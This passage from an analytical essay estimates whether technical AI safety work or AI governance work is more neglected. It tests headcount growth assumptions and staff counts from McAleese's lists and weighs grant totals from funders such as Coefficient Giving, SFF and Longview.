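If the deadline is the end of 2028, governance growth only has to slow from 71% to 68% a year for the reversal to disappear. The depreciation rates matter much less. Swapping them, so that technical work loses 40% a year and governance work 15%, lowers the ratio of effective stocks to 1.15, which still leaves governance more neglected. Even if all governance work lasted as well as referendum victories, which lose 0.9% a year, technical work would have to lose about 38% a year to become the more neglected of the two.

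So the result depends mostly on the 71% growth rate, which depends on the estimate of 100 non-technical staff in 2022. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reworked McAleese's early figures and gave a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 193 people for governance and strategy. If the true number was 193, governance grew by 37% a year and its total by the end of 2028 would be about 4,800 person-years. If it was 36, governance grew by 140% a year and the total would be about 11,900.

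Google Scholar profiles provide some separate evidence of rapid growth. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest, and in 2025 he found more than 300, which is growth of 88% a year. However, people can add a fashionable label to their profile without changing what they work on.

### What the lists imply about earlier years

McAleese's lists give a founding year and a current headcount for each organisation. To chart the field's history, he assumed that every organisation had always had its 2025 headcount. The chart therefore counts 30 technical safety staff at DeepMind in every year since 2010, a total of 480 person-years, or about a seventh of the technical stock. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were doing this research then, while the chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that the chart was too high. In 2022 he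 had instead assumed each organisation began with one person and grew steadily.

The next table shows the stock under five possible histories. The last column continues each history's growth to the end of 2028.

| Assumed history | Technical stock | Governance stock | Ratio of stocks | Ratio of totals to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 26% and 71% a year | 2,900 | 1,200 | 2.4 | 0.97 |
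| Steady growth of 21% and 30% a year | 3,500 | 2,200 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Every organisation always had its 2025 headcount | 3,500 | 2,900 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Every organisation grew steadily from one person | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Technical growth of 26% a year; governance on a straight line from zero in 2010 | 2,900 | 4,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The second row shows the rates McAleese reports from fitting curves to his charts. He held each organisation's headcount constant, so the charts show growth only when someone founds a new organisation, not when existing groups hire. This assumption also inflates the stock. Between 2022 and 2025, the constant-headcount series grows by only 16% a year for technical work and 18% for governance.

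The last row reverses the ranking by stock. McAleese says that a straight line fits the non-technical data well, and a line from zero in 2010 to 500 in 2025 adds up to 4,000 person-years. That total is almost certainly too high, since the third row reaches only 2,900 even though it counts every organisation at its full 2025 staff from its first day. A straight line also can't have a constant growth rate of 30%, because its percentage growth falls every year, to about 7% by 2025.

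The lists also give reason to doubt that governance is the younger field. Weighted by staff, the governance organisations average about 5.9 years old and the active technical ones about 5.0. Organisations founded by 2022 account for 294 of the governance staff in 2025, almost three times McAleese's 2022 estimate for the whole governance field. These organisations may have tripled in size, but it is at least as likely that his first count missed some of them or used a narrower definition, in which case part of the 71% growth did not occur.

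McAleese records the technical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as ending in 2024, so neither counts towards the 2025 flow, but together they account for about 450 person-years of the technical stock if their headcounts were constant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also appears on the governance list from 2024, as an advocacy group with five staff.

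### Who the lists leave out

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out many academics who work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. He also said that several Chinese groups were missing and that his centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. McAleese agreed that his figures were a proxy for the size of the field.

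Conference papers suggest that this gap is large. Based on their titles and abstracts, 999 of the papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, were about AI safety. Only about 150 of the 954 with available full text had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of the people who wrote the remaining papers probably spend most of their time on other subjects, so they can't be counted as full-time safety researchers. Still, these papers make it hard to believe that 604 FTEs is close to the total.

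Companies are another gap. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A March 2026 count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai is much higher. According to a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies together employ more than 11,000 people.

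If all 373 did technical work, replacing McAleese's 85 with them would raise the technical field to about 890 and the annual ratio from 1.2 to 1.8. But Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, people on temporary fellowships and those who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. On the other hand, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety work was part of all its key teams. An outsider can't determine the right number, and a company where everyone does some safety work has no obvious headcount to report.

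McAleese's governance list includes ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind but omits Anthropic. He promised to add more companies after a commenter complained that he had included DeepMind but not its rivals.

That commenter mainly objected that the non-technical label is too broad. He worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the list credits with 25 FTEs, and thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The others studied ethics and the humanities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the European AI Office also have wide remits. If only a quarter of the 105 FTEs at these four organisations were counted, the governance total would fall to about 420 people and the annual ratio would rise to 1.4. The list also contains grantmakers and forecasters, whose work supports technical research as well.

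The counts contain some small errors. An earlier edition listed Apart Research, which supports new safety researchers, twice. In the corrected edition, the total under the technical table is still 645, though the rows add up to 629. The non-technical table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, while the text gives 49 organisations with 500. These differences barely affect the comparison. The missing academics and company staff could affect it more, because they are probably mostly technical rather than split equally between the two fields.

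### Grants in a single year

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an open funding platform, gives yearly totals for the main grantmakers. The 2025 totals add up to about $566 million, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of this, followed by Longview Philanthropy with $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with $35 million and Macroscopic with $30 million.

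The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, so a $1 million gift is 0.05% of the 2026 figure, compared with 0.18% of the 2025 one. An estimator who uses annual spending and picks the wrong year could be off by a factor of three, regardless of how much the choice between annual and cumulative spending changes the estimate.

But much of the 2026 figure was still planned giving. Coefficient Giving had allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks, a category that may include more than AI. By 1 November its public database showed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund uses to measure its AI safety giving. Adding three announced grants missing from the database, worth a combined $240 million or more, brings the total to about $530 million, just over half the allocation. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, had said it was finalising more than $130 million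 in grants for AI resilience, its programme on AI risks, but had not published a list of them.

Multi-year grants complicate an annual count. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million over three years. Counting the whole grant in 2025 makes that year's total about $17 million higher than spreading it evenly would. Adding the whole grant to the cumulative total is also premature, because some of the money pays for work that BlueDot hasn't done yet. A German foundation's €50 million commitment over three to seven years should be spread out in the same way.

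BlueDot also makes grants of its own. An estimator who adds its giving to Coefficient's may therefore count the same dollars twice.

The funding looks high for the number of people counted. Governments and the largest AI companies employ about 250 of the people on McAleese's lists. Dividing the $566 million among the other 850 gives more than $650,000 each, well above most salaries. Some of the money pays for computing power or for salaries in later years, but the lists may also leave out many of the people whom the grants support.

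### Grants added up over the years

The largest running total comes from Trace, a database that Manifund built from public grant records, tax filings and other lists. In 2026 it tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. A $1 million gift adds about 0.04% to that total. Where funders don't report their donations, Trace relies on guesses.

Assuming steady growth gives a lower cumulative total. Effective altruism donors spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. If spending grew at a constant rate to $566 million in 2025, it grew 56% a year, and cumulative spending reached about $1.6 billion by the end of that year. Trace also includes part of 2026 and covers more funders.

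Four funders have both a recent figure and a running total:

| Funder | Recent giving | Running total | Recent share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million in 2026 | $216 million since 2019 | 30% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $25 million in 2026 | $47 million since 2023 | 53% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $177 million in the first half of 2026 | $266 million since 2018 | 67% |
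| BlueDot Impact | $9.1 million in 2026 | $9.15 million | almost all |

A field that relied on SFF would therefore have a much larger stock for each dollar of current funding than one that relied on BlueDot.

The tactical fund's figures are mostly Manifund's estimates, and individual grants account for only 9% of its total. Longview's figures come from the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which reports that the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. A jump that large could partly reflect a change in what the website counts.

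### Money that cannot be divided between the fields

Nobody can repeat the full comparison in dollars, because the biggest grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, doesn't separate technical work from governance. It said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building together. Field-building includes courses, events and career advice for people who go into technical work or governance. Coefficient Giving's grants database sorts grants by fund, and one of the two relevant funds also covers other catastrophic risks.

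If all $351 million went to technical research and the other $215 million of the year's $566 million total went to governance, technical research would have received 1.6 times as much as governance. If half of the $351 million supported governance instead, technical research would have received less than half as much as governance. The records don't rule out either split.

Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* confirms a figure of $28 million for the grantmaker's technical safety grants in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. The $351 million is more than twelve times as large, but most of the difference probably comes from its wider category rather than from one year's growth in technical funding. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore wouldn't isolate the money for field-building.

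SFF's records have a similar gap. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* found that 86% of that year's $34 million went to AI, or about $30 million. In 2026 SFF divided its main round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, which don't correspond to technical research and governance. Trace assigns causes to grants, but Manifund warns that AI does most of the tagging and may get it wrong.

A few sums clearly belong to either technical or governance work. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to academic research on AI safety in 2025, which counts as technical work. Public First says it spent $63 million on the 2026 midterms, which counts as governance. That is about as much as SFF gave to all its causes that year, but Manifund's list of grantmakers doesn't include Public First. Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe safety groups like Public First as a major funding force by October 2026 in *Leading the Future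 stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Counting only grants therefore makes governance look more neglected than it is, and more so for 2026 than for earlier years.

Government institutes often do both kinds of work. McAleese divides the UK's AI Security Institute into 50 technical and 25 governance staff, but its computers and offices serve both groups. The institute also runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million with money from companies and foundations, and no one has published how much each gave. An estimate that adds the fund to its donors' own totals will count some of that money twice.

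In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is more than a sixth of what the listed grantmakers gave in 2025, but Congress hasn't passed the bill, so the money doesn't belong in either the annual or the cumulative total. If the bill passes, the money will be hard to classify as either technical or governance funding, because the centre would license outside auditors, which is governance work, but would need technical staff to judge their audits.
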